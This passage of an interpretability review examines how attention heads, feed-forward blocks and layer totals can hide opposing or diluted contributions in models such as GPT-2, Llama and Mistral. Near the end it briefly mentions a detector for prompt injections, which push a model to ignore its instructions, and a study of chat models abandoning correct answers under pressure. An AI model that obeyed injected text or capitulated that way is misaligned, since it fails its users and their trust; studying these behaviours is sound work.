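Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the residual connection and normalization "largely cancel" the mixing, but the ratio can fall from 85.2% to 22.3% without vectors opposing each other. The residual connection adds a vector much longer than any the heads add, which outweighs the heads' contribution but leaves it in the sum at full size. The ratio is also for a single layer, and mixing accumulates over a model's depth. Models with fewer layers mix more in each layer, with 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large.

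These figures can still hide cancellation. The calculation sums the vectors from all heads and all other tokens before measuring the length of the result, so opposing vectors have already cancelled.

### Feed-forward blocks in the attention map

A feed-forward block works on each position separately, so it can't bring in information from other tokens. But the vector it receives already mixes information from several tokens, and the block can change the proportions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this change in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*.

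The obstacle is the activation function $g$ inside the block, because $g(a+b)$ does not equal $g(a)+g(b)$. They get around it with integrated gradients, which average the slope of $g$ along a straight path from zero to the actual input. Suppose a neuron's input is $s=\sum_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the part that comes from token $j$. Token $j$'s share of the neuron's output is then

$$x_j\int_0^1 g'(ts)\,dt = x_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}$$

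and the shares add up to exactly $g(s)$. Within one neuron, every token's part gets the same factor, which lies between 0 and 1 for GELU, the activation function in BERT. If two tokens supply +3 and −2, the factor is 0.84 and their shares are +2.52 and −1.68. If they supply +2 and −3, the factor is only 0.16. The proportions change in the output vector because different neurons have different factors.

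Kobayashi and colleagues used Wikipedia excerpts and film reviews to analyse 11 masked language models (nine versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa) and two models that predict the next word, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million. For each text, they made maps before and after each step in the layer, with cells giving the length of every token's contribution to every position. They measured the change between two maps as $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between their cells, so 0 means that the ranking stayed the same.

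The feed-forward network changed the map by an average of 0.21 per layer in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. It often strengthened links between parts of the same expression, such as "soap" and "opera". Most of the change disappeared after the residual connection and the next normalization.

The residual connection and normalization account for this. In most layers, the residual connection adds a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. This vector again outweighs the feed-forward network's change to the map without opposing it. Normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and tends to give small weights to the few coordinates where the feed-forward output has unusually large values. In the layers where the feed-forward network changes the map most, the correlation between a coordinate's weight and its average size in the feed-forward output ranged from −0.45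 to −0.78 in the BERT models and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2.

Leaving out the 1% of coordinates with the smallest normalization weights, about 8 of 768, reduced the feed-forward network's measured effect from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. So most of the network's apparent effect on the map came from a few coordinates that normalization then shrinks.

Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that the large values act as flags for a possible change in mixing, which normalization then mostly removes, and they take this as a hint of redundancy in the layer. But much of the "cancelled" effect could instead come from measuring lengths before normalization rescales the coordinates. Length depends on squares, so eight coordinates of size 20 among 760 of size 1 supply 81% of the squared length. A map computed before normalization could change a lot because of coordinates that hardly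 affect the next block.

The effect of normalization also depends on its position. BERT normalizes the stream itself, so the shrinking is permanent. GPT-2 normalizes only the copy that each block reads, so the large values stay in the stream, where later layers can read them with different weights. For GPT-2, the finding means that the next attention block receives little of the change. These models are all small and several years old, and the three papers matter here mainly because they show how the measurement developed.

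### What a length leaves out

Every norm-based score depends on a property of vector addition. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\lVert u+v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 + 2\,u\cdot v$$

The dot product $u\cdot v$ is at most $\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$, and reaches that value only if both vectors point the same way. Therefore $\lVert u+v\rVert^2$ is at most $(\lVert u\rVert+\lVert v\rVert)^2$, so the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths.

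The vectors $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(0,-3)$ have lengths 5 and 3, and their sum, $(3,1)$, has length 3.16. If credit is divided in proportion to length, $v$ gets 37.5%, although it points largely against $u$ and makes the result shorter. If $v$ were $(0,3)$, it would get the same 37.5%, but the sum would have length 7.6. A length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token adds to the output or takes away from it.

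The shortfall alone doesn't prove that the vectors oppose each other either. Two vectors of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles have a sum of length 5 rather than 7, even though neither cancels any of the other.

### A score with a sign

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, restore the sign by measuring how far each token's vector points along the output of attention. With $o$ for that output and $\tilde v_j$ for token $j$'s value vector after the output block, the score is

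$$c_j = \frac{o\cdot \alpha_j \tilde v_j}{\lVert o\rVert^2} = \alpha_j \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\times\cos(o,\tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length and the direction. The scores add up to 1, either within one head or over all heads and tokens of a layer, depending on which output the analyst uses for $o$. In the two-vector example, $u$ scores 13/10 and $v$ scores −3/10. Since the total is 1, the retained share is $1/\sum_j |c_j|$, which is 0.625 here.

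In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between a token's vector and the output varies a great deal around a mean of about 0.012, and vector lengths ignore this variation. To test whether including direction improves the score, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens' value vectors in every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by attention weight, by weight times length, by the same product divided by the output's length, and by contribution weight. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should damage the model's predictions a lot, and removing the bottom ones should damage them very little. On grade-school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best on both measures for every model and removal rate, and including direction brought the largest single improvement. The four methods placed in largely the same order on web text.

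This is decent evidence for the projection, but the experiment doesn't test the sign because it ranks tokens by the absolute value of $c_j$, so −0.3 and +0.3 rank equally. The main test also never removes attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one in a text, that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. When sinks could be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. The models degraded more gradually when tokens were ranked by contribution weight, though in Qwen3-8B removing the lowest-ranked tokens did early damage because some sinks were among them.

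The sign matters most for attention sinks, today's counterpart to BERT's separator token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token of a text receives 71% of the attention on average and has a contribution weight of 14%. (The paper lists identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a copying error.) The first token's value vector is short, which fits the older view that attending to it does nothing. But it points slightly against the other tokens' value vectors, with a cosine of about −0.2, while those vectors have a cosine of about +0.2 with one another.

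Cunningham and Muça Cirone infer that the first token (the sink) actively suppresses the small contributions from many weakly attended tokens. A head's output is therefore smallest when the sink gets most but not all of the attention. If the other tokens average to a vector of length 1, and the sink's vector has length 0.3 and a cosine of −0.2 to that average, the output is smallest when the sink gets 88% of the attention. Its length is then 0.27, compared with 0.3 when the sink gets 100%.

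To test the idea, the paper shrinks the first token's value vector step by step in layers 2 to 30, and the model's predictions get steadily worse. The sink's vector therefore affects the predictions. But shrinking it reduces its whole contribution, including the part at right angles to the other tokens' vectors, so the experiment can't show that the opposing part is what matters. Removing only the opposing part would test that directly.

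The measure's formula gives it two weaknesses. A small denominator can inflate the scores, as it did unit A's percentages. For example, $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(-3,-3.9)$ score +40 and −39. The measure also ignores cancellation at right angles to the output. The vectors $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$ sum to $(2,0)$, and each scores 0.5, as if they agreed perfectly. Removing either one would turn the output by about 84 degrees and make it five times as long. Comparing lengths would have revealed this cancellation, because the two vectors' lengths total 20.1 and their sum has length 2.

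Contribution weights also measure only a token's contribution to the attention output. A token can dominate that output and still be irrelevant to the next word, so the analyst needs direct logit attribution to measure the token's effect on a word.

### A forbidden word in the last layer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used direct logit attribution to study why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct says a word that the prompt forbids. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each of 2,500 prompts asked for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and had a second version that also told the model not to use the natural answer. The figures below come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran all experiments after finding errors in the first.

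Failures are prompts where the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word despite the instruction. The comparison includes only prompts where the model would have given that word with a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, so successes and failures start from a similar position. The table below shows layer 27's average contributions to the forbidden word's logit, and its last two columns are calculated from those averages.

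| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward | Whole layer | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (465 prompts) | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 | 0.78 |
| Failure (438 prompts) | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 | 0.88 |
| Failure minus success | +0.40 | +2.77 | +3.17 | |

An analyst with a single score per layer would correctly conclude that layer 27 promotes the forbidden word in both groups, and does so about 37% more strongly when the model fails (+11.65 versus +8.48). That increase mostly reflects the larger cause, the feed-forward block, which accounts for 87% of the difference between the groups. But the analyst could not tell from the totals that attention in the same layer lowers the word's logit, or that this opposing contribution is a third weaker in failures. An analyst who wanted to strengthen the instruction would therefore have no reason to look at that layer's attention.

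Attention weights would not have revealed it either. The signed contribution separates failures from successes here, but the weights are nearly the same in both. Averaged over layers, the weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both.

Explaining a single logit is still a problem after the layer is split in two. In successes, layer 27 adds 8.5 to the forbidden word's logit, but Rana finds that the word's probability, read off after each layer, peaks around layer 25 and then falls to 0.22 at the end. The difference between that logit and the logit of the word the model actually chose would have been easier to interpret.

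The split into attention and feed-forward contributions also gives little evidence about causes. Rana tested causes by activation patching on 250 prompts from all levels of baseline probability, half of them successes. At the position where the answer begins, Rana replaced the residual stream after one layer with its value from the run without the instruction. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 when applied after layer 26 and by 0.38 after layer 27. The second increase is true by construction, because layer 27 is the last layer and the state after it fully determines the prediction, so patching there reproduces the answer that the model gives without the instruction.

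After the patch at layer 26, the stream at the answer position contains nothing from the instruction. Only attention in layer 27, the last layer, can bring that information back, by reading earlier positions. The forbidden word still ends up 0.14 less likely than without the instruction, so this attention must have started that part of the suppression. The feed-forward block reads the stream after attention has written to it, so it may have carried out some of that suppression.

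This makes the 87% less impressive. Direct logit attribution credits the feed-forward block with the whole difference in its own output, even if attention caused part of it. Patching the feed-forward output separately could help divide the credit, but Rana patched only the stream and the attention outputs. Replacing a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10 on average.

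The finer reading is more informative than the layer total here because it reveals an opposing contribution, and the patching results independently support a suppressing role for attention in the last layer. The evidence comes from one model and one-word answers. The value −1.18 is also a sum over all the attention heads in the layer, so some heads may raise the forbidden word's logit while others lower it by much more than 1.18.

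## Heads in one layer that push opposite ways in GPT-2 small

Rana's score of −1.18 for the last attention block does not show whether heads inside the block oppose each other. For GPT-2 small, published measurements of single heads are enough to answer that question for one layer and one task.

### The task and its heads

In indirect object identification, the task used in the John-and-Mary prompts of earlier sections, a model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name an average of 3.56 logits above the wrong one, and scored it higher in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off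 the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably because the right name must score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A head's label gives its layer and its number, both counted from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, the second-to-last layer. The main route through the circuit has three steps:

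1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads register that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that write directly to the output. They replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only through the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks, with all other heads held at their original outputs. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, strongly raised the logit difference. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 strongly lowered it. They also attend to the names, but they reduce the logit of the name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

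### What the total for layer 10 hides

Layer 10 contains the name mover 10.0, the negative head 10.7 and four "backup" heads, which contribute little until someone disables the regular name movers. To check that every head in the circuit mattered, Wang and colleagues removed heads in sequence, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They published the average logit difference before and after each removal, and each contribution below is one value minus the other.

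| Head | Group | Heads already removed | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name mover | 9.9 | +0.35 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 9.9, 10.0, 9.6 | +0.23 |
| 10.6 | Backup | The same and 10.10 | +0.23 |
| 10.2 | Backup | The same and 10.6 | +0.16 |
| 10.1 | Backup | The same and 10.2 | +0.12 |
| 10.7 | Negative | 11.10 | −0.94 |
| Sum | | | +0.15 |

The absolute values add up to 2.03, so the retained share is 0.15/2.03, or about 0.07. Head 10.7 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.94, which divides the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 2.6. But a chart by layer would give layer 10 less than half the score of head 10.0 and make the layer look almost irrelevant to the task.

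These figures are only illustrative, because each head's contribution depends on which heads were already removed. Removing head 10.7 from the intact circuit raises the logit difference by 0.65 instead of 0.94. With that value, the layer's total is +0.44 and the retained share is 0.25. But the backup heads contribute less while the name movers are working, so the total in the intact circuit could also be close to zero or negative. The paper is also inconsistent about the complete circuit's logit difference, which is 2.62 in these records and 3.10 in the main text.

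Six scores of these sizes would total 0.15 or less in 4 of the 64 possible sign combinations, so the small total is weak evidence that the heads have learned to oppose each other. Their weights are better evidence. When Wang and colleagues fed a name mover a single name, that name was among the five tokens it favoured most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They repeated the test on the negative heads with the sign of the output flipped and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The negative heads also pushed against the correct token when a sequence of random tokens was repeated, so their opposition isn't limited to names.

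### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 is useful on ordinary text, where its main function is to suppress words that the model is about to repeat. For the prefix "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" because that word is now a strong prediction, and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The same steps explain why 10.7 opposes the right answer on the names task. The name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so 10.7 lowers its logit even though "Mary" is correct.

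Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what head 10.7 would write if it attended to a single token, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of them, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also gave the head the vector that represents predicting a particular token, and in 95.7% of cases it attended most to that token. A head that only attends to repeated words might pass this second test too, because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. But the match was much weaker when they used the vector for a token the model has just read, so the head does seem to respond to predictions.

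The ablation test removes everything from the head except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly there. From each of these outputs it keeps only the part that lowers the same token's logit, and it replaces the rest with averages. McDougall and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities then moved from their original values (the KL divergence, $\overline D_{\text{kept}}$) and compared this with the shift from averaging out the head's whole direct effect ($\overline D_{\text{removed}}$):

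$$\text{share explained} = 1-\frac{\overline D_{\text{kept}}}{\overline D_{\text{removed}}}$$

On a large sample of web text, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect.

How much of the original head's effect the stripped-down head reproduces depends on how one adds up the changes in loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually follows. When McDougall and colleagues added up the changes with their signs, the stripped-down head reproduced 82% of the effect. When they added up absolute changes, it reproduced only 45%, because errors in opposite directions no longer offset each other. The original head also makes predictions worse at almost as many positions as it makes them better. On average it lowers the loss, but this average effect is much smaller than its effects at single positions.

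The evidence for what determines where head 10.7 attends is weaker. In the main test, the head kept its real attention weights for the selected tokens. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model predicted each token, the share explained fell to 25%. Including similar words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token raised it to 61%. So how strongly the model predicts a word only partly explains why 10.7 attends to it.

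### A stored fact against a contradicting context

The same two heads stand out in a task where the right answer is a fact the model learned in training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with the stored fact, "Apple", or copy "Google" from the context. It ranked the context's answer above the stored fact in 96% of cases.

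Ortu and colleagues scored each block by how much more it raised the context's answer than the factual answer. Attention blocks mattered more than feed-forward blocks, and most of the effect came from the later layers. The last attention block, with a score of about −0.8, was the only one they reported favouring the factual answer. They suggested that attention might bring in factual information there.

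The scores for single heads point to a different explanation. Several heads strongly favour the context, including 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10, all of which also copy names in the names task. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the fact and account for 33% and 37% of all negative scores in the model. But they attend to "Google", not to the part of the prompt about the iPhone, and they lower the logit of "Google". They gave the context's answer the lowest logits of any heads, at −1.13 and −1.05. Both also gave the fact a logit below their layer's average, so they don't seem to raise it. The block-level total correctly shows that layer 11 favours the fact, but it suggests the wrong reason. The total for layer 10 doesn't show that head 10.7 opposes the context.

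Two interventions confirm that the heads matter. Removing both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the context's answer by five raised the share to about 50%. Ortu and colleagues chose the best of four factors, which somewhat inflates the second result, but that choice alone can't account for such a large increase.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 "support the fact" in the sense that they raise the "Apple" logit relative to the "Google" logit. They could do this by raising "Apple" or by lowering "Google", and the separate logits favour the latter. Copy suppression also explains the results on both tasks. On the names task, there is no stored fact to support, and the heads oppose the right answer because the model is copying it. A prompt whose context correctly names Apple would be a direct test, since the heads should lower "Apple" if they suppress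 copies and raise it if they support facts.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, replicated the original study's main results but found problems with its data. The study was supposed to include only prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly when the misleading sentence is absent, but the model gave the factual answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000. They built a filtered set of 6,098 prompts and again found specialized heads. When they turned the second sentence into a question, so that the model could no longer simply repeat the first one, the logit of the context's answer fell markedly. This would be expected if the heads that favour the context work by copying.

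Dotsinski and colleagues also found limits that neither description of the heads predicts. Changing the heads' attention had little effect on topics that were rare in the original data, more than half of which was about vehicles or computers. In some categories, the fact was already part of the subject's name, so the model could also have produced the right answer by copying. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head strongly favoured the context, but support for the fact was spread over several heads, and the heads were much less specialized than in GPT-2 small. The concentration of most of the opposition in two heads may therefore be specific to the smaller model.

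### Opposed groups in newer models

In larger models, groups of heads can oppose each other. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). The prompts list sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels of sentences from the same class and copy them, while about two dozen "brake" heads write against the most recent label in the prompt.

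Removing the brakes nearly triples the margin (the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one) and leaves the model biased toward the most recent label. If effects were additive, the brakes would contribute about −2 for every +3 from the rest of the model. A score that summed the two groups would then be about +1, a fifth of their combined magnitude of 5.

Dilution is also a problem here. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the logit, so a total contribution of 1.3 to the answer requires at least seven heads, and a reader's contribution is hard to see among Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads. Head-level scores can miss such a group unless the analyst also knows which heads do the same job. Gao and Gao identified the groups by their function and found the same groups in all three models, although different heads filled each role.

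The brakes are classified as negative heads, like head 10.7. They are only partly similar, because the brakes act against the most recent label, while 10.7 acts against an earlier word that the model currently predicts. In both cases, a group of heads consistently lowers the score of a token that other heads copy.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) built the possibility of opposing heads into their measure. They studied a version of the DeBERTa language model that detects prompt injections, which are texts that try to manipulate a language model into ignoring its instructions. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $k$ is

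$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\,C_{k,h}\,\alpha_k$$

where $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the head's direct push toward "injection" (positive) or "benign" (negative), $C_{k,h}$ is its share of the layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of the contribution from all layers. The total over all heads measures which way the model leans. According to Bouger and colleagues, a total near zero means that opposing influences compensate for each other.

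A total near zero could also mean that all heads have weak scores, so Bouger and colleagues' separate plots of the positive and negative sums by depth are helpful. Through most of the network, both sums grow and largely offset each other. The positive sum jumps in the last layers when the model wrongly flags a harmless text, and the negative sum jumps there when the model misses an attack. One couldn't tell from the net score alone whether an error came from a stronger push in one direction or a weaker push in the other.

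Averaging over texts can hide even more. For missed attacks, head 6 of the last layer has both the largest average positive score (+0.07) and the largest average negative score (−0.06). Averaging all its scores together could make it look inactive, even though it is one of the most influential heads.

The ablation results support the measure only weakly. Removing the six heads with the strongest scores for correctly recognized harmless texts made the model misclassify just 9 more of roughly 20,000 such texts, but also miss 138 more attacks. Bouger and colleagues suspect that other heads compensate for the loss. It may also be that the removed heads don't matter much for harmless texts. Removing six random heads for comparison would help decide between the two explanations.

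### Heads that compensate for one another

A general objection to scores for single heads is that other heads can compensate when a head is removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight backup heads took over much of the copying, and the negative heads pushed less strongly against the right name. One of them, head 10.7, even began to push slightly towards it. The score of −0.94 for 10.7 and the label "negative" therefore describe the head in a particular setting.

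Copy suppression explains some of this, because 10.7 has less to suppress when the name movers no longer copy "Mary". McDougall and colleagues measured how each later head's direct contribution changed after they disabled the name movers, and 39% of the total recovery came from 10.7 and 11.10. When they replaced only the input that these two heads receive from the name movers, both heads attended about equally to the right and wrong names instead of more to the right one. The rest of the recovery came from backup heads, which the name movers' output normally keeps from attending to the name. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it.

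The negative heads also compensate for each other. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, removing 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by 0.65 and removing 11.10 alone raises it by 0.51, but removing both raises it by 1.45, which is more than the sum of 1.16. When one head is missing, more of the copied prediction remains for the other to suppress. Scores for the separate heads therefore understate their combined effect.

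Removing a head can shift the logit difference in the opposite direction from what its direct effect suggests. Head 9.6 is a name mover whose direct effect favors the right name, but once 9.9 and 10.0 were removed, removing 9.6 as well raised the logit difference by 0.20. Less suppression and more activity in the backup heads could together have outweighed the loss of its own contribution. A ranking based on this one removal would wrongly count 9.6 as opposing the right name.

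Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

The opposition in layer 10 is real despite the objection, because the opposition also appears in the heads' direct effects. As with the early head in GELU-4L, direct effects don't predict what would happen if a head were removed. Layer totals don't solve this problem well, because heads can compensate for heads in other layers. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, their backups are in layers 9 to 11, and head 10.7 has the same function as head 11.10.

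Grouping heads by function better predicts the effect of removing them. Removing only the three name movers lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, which makes copying look like a minor part of the task, but removing six of the backups as well lowers it to 0.81. Groups based on function can still miss heads. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two as much as 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, so the groups don't yet explain how all the heads depend on one another.

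## Information readable in single heads but weaker in their sum

The sum of several heads can hide what one of them carries, either because the heads oppose each other, as they do in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, or because the other heads dilute it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) uses dilution to explain a result about Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Unlike attribution scores, the scores in that study measure what an analyst can read from a component's output, whether or not the model uses it.

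### A map of demographic groups

Some researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents. Robbani asked whether Mistral-7B represents demographic groups in a way that matches how those groups differ in opinion. The opinions come from the Pew American Trends Panel, a large US survey. Each group combines two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, and the study covers 169 groups from six pairs of attributes. The measurement has four steps:

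1. For every two groups $i$ and $j$ from the same attribute pair, average the Wasserstein distance between their answers over up to 300 questions. This distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one group's distribution into the other's.
2. Give the model a short prompt that states a respondent's two attributes, and record the vectors at the last token. Do this with four different wordings and average the results.
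3. At each location $\ell$ in the model, calculate the cosine distance between the two groups' vectors.
4. Compare the two lists of distances by rank correlation:

$$\rho_\ell = \mathrm{Spearman}\big(D^{\text{survey}}_{ij},\; D^{\ell}_{ij}\big)$$

Robbani calls $\rho_\ell$ the fidelity of the location. It is 1 if the distances between groups rank in the same order in the model as in the survey. The study measures it at 33 points along the residual stream, in all 1,024 heads and in all 32 feed-forward blocks. A head's output has 128 coordinates at the point where Robbani reads it, and the stream has 4,096.

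The best head had higher fidelity than the best point in the stream for all six attribute pairs. The gap was largest for religion and party (0.60 versus 0.26) and for race and party (0.61 versus 0.34). When compared within the same layer, the stream had higher fidelity than the best of the 32 heads in only 3 of 186 combinations of layer and attribute pair.

Robbani's explanation is that the other components' outputs in the stream can dilute a signal that only a few heads carry. A rough model shows how much dilution this would take. Suppose the distances in the stream are the sum of one head's distances and unrelated distances from everything else, with $k$ times the variance. The correlation with the survey then falls to

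$$\rho_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{head}}}{\sqrt{1+k}}$$

and a drop from 0.60 to 0.26 requires a $k$ of about 4.3. Hundreds of other components could easily supply that much unrelated variation. But cancellation, as by the erasers in GELU-4L, could also produce the gap. Robbani has no measurement that separates the two. One could add other heads' outputs to the best head's output one at a time. Fidelity would fall gradually under dilution and drop sharply under cancellation when an opposing head joined.

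A vector that all groups share could also mask the differences between them. The groups' vectors in the stream do point in nearly the same direction, but subtracting their mean lowered fidelity in all three attribute pairs that Robbani tested. Robbani did not try this on the two pairs with the largest gaps.

### The best of many noisy scores

Some of the heads' advantage could be luck, because each layer has 32 heads but only one stream. If all 33 were equally informative, each would have a 1-in-33 chance of scoring highest, and the stream would score highest at 5 or 6 of the 186 points on average. It scored highest at 3, which is close to that.

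The problem is worse when the best head is chosen from the whole model. Suppose neither the heads nor the stream contain any information, and every score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The highest of 1,024 head scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.32, and one time in twenty it exceeds 0.39. The highest score from 33 points in the stream is typically 0.21. The best head would therefore seem to beat the stream by 0.11 purely by chance.

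Neuroscientists face the same problem when they search thousands of brain locations for a signal. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls selecting and testing on the same data "double dipping". *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* simulates this error using 160 samples with 20,000 random features unrelated to the two classes. A classifier reached 91% accuracy when the researchers chose the features using all the samples. When they used only the training samples, accuracy was between 45% and 56%, about the same as guessing.

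### Held-out selection and permutation maxima

Held-out selection estimates how good the chosen head really is. Robbani's version works as follows:

1. Score every head using three of the four prompt wordings.
2. Choose the head with the highest score.
3. Score that head, and only that head, on the fourth wording.
4. Repeat with each of the other wordings held out.

Luck that depends on the wording doesn't carry over to step 3, but luck that depends on the groups does, because all four wordings describe the same groups and the survey distances stay the same. In a second version, Robbani therefore chose the head on a random half of the groups, scored it on the other half, and took the median of 200 such splits.

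Permutation maxima answer a different question, which is whether the best head scores higher than the best head would by chance:

1. Shuffle the group labels in the survey table, so that each group gets another group's answers.
2. Recalculate the fidelity of all 1,024 heads and record only the highest.
3. Repeat many times (2,000 in this study).
4. Count how many of the recorded maxima are at least as high as the real one.

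If $b$ of $N$ maxima are at least as high, a common formula for the p-value, used for example in *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations*, is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

where the added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible orders. With 2,000 shuffles the smallest possible value is just under 0.0005.

The method records maxima because a false positive occurs somewhere in the model exactly when the highest score passes the threshold. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that a threshold based on the shuffled maxima therefore controls the chance of even one false positive. Shuffling the labels also leaves the heads' vectors unchanged, so the test accounts for similarity between heads. According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, analysts can apply the same threshold to every location, so they can count the heads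 that pass.

In Robbani's shuffles, the best head's score averaged between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the attribute pair, and its 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46. The best head's real score exceeded that percentile for all six pairs. This is good evidence that some heads carry information about how the groups differ, but the test compares heads only with chance, not with the stream.

### What remains of the heads' advantage

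To compare heads with the stream more fairly, Robbani applied held-out selection by wording to both. Robbani also included 1,024 random projections of the stream to 128 coordinates as a third set of candidates, to test whether heads score higher only because their vectors are smaller or because there are more of them to choose from.

| Attribute pair | Best stream point, uncorrected | Best head, uncorrected | Stream, held out | Head, held out | Random projection, held out |
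|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Robbani concludes that the advantage holds for five of the six pairs, all except education and income, where the margin is 0.03. The random projections score about the same as the full stream, so vector size doesn't explain the advantage.

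However, the random projections can't show that the stream lacks the information, because they roughly preserve the distances between vectors and so should score about the same as the stream. A projection trained to find the signal might recover it, since the head's output is still one of the terms in the sum. The dilution that Robbani found affects cosine distances over the whole stream and may not affect a trained projection.

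This comparison also does not correct for luck that depends on the groups. Splitting the groups in half tests the heads more strictly. The resulting head scores are still higher than the stream's uncorrected best for religion and party (0.52), race and party (0.52), and age and party (0.63), but lower for the other three pairs. The three higher scores are convincing because the stream keeps its selection advantage here, which also makes the three lower scores weak evidence against the heads. In a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the held-out head again scored clearly higher than the uncorrected stream for religion and party (0.56 against 0.37).

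The spread of the signal across heads also fits dilution fairly well. For education and income, most heads have a fidelity above 0.3, so summing should dilute the signal less. For religion and party, the average head scores at most 0.23 in any quarter of the model's layers, far below the best head's 0.60. Age and party fits less well, because most heads carry that signal too, yet the best head still has a held-out advantage of 0.13.

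### Capitulation in eight models

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a hidden head-level signal in a different behaviour and found little sign of one. They asked eight chat models trivia questions and challenged correct answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?". The models often switched to a wrong answer, which the paper calls capitulation.

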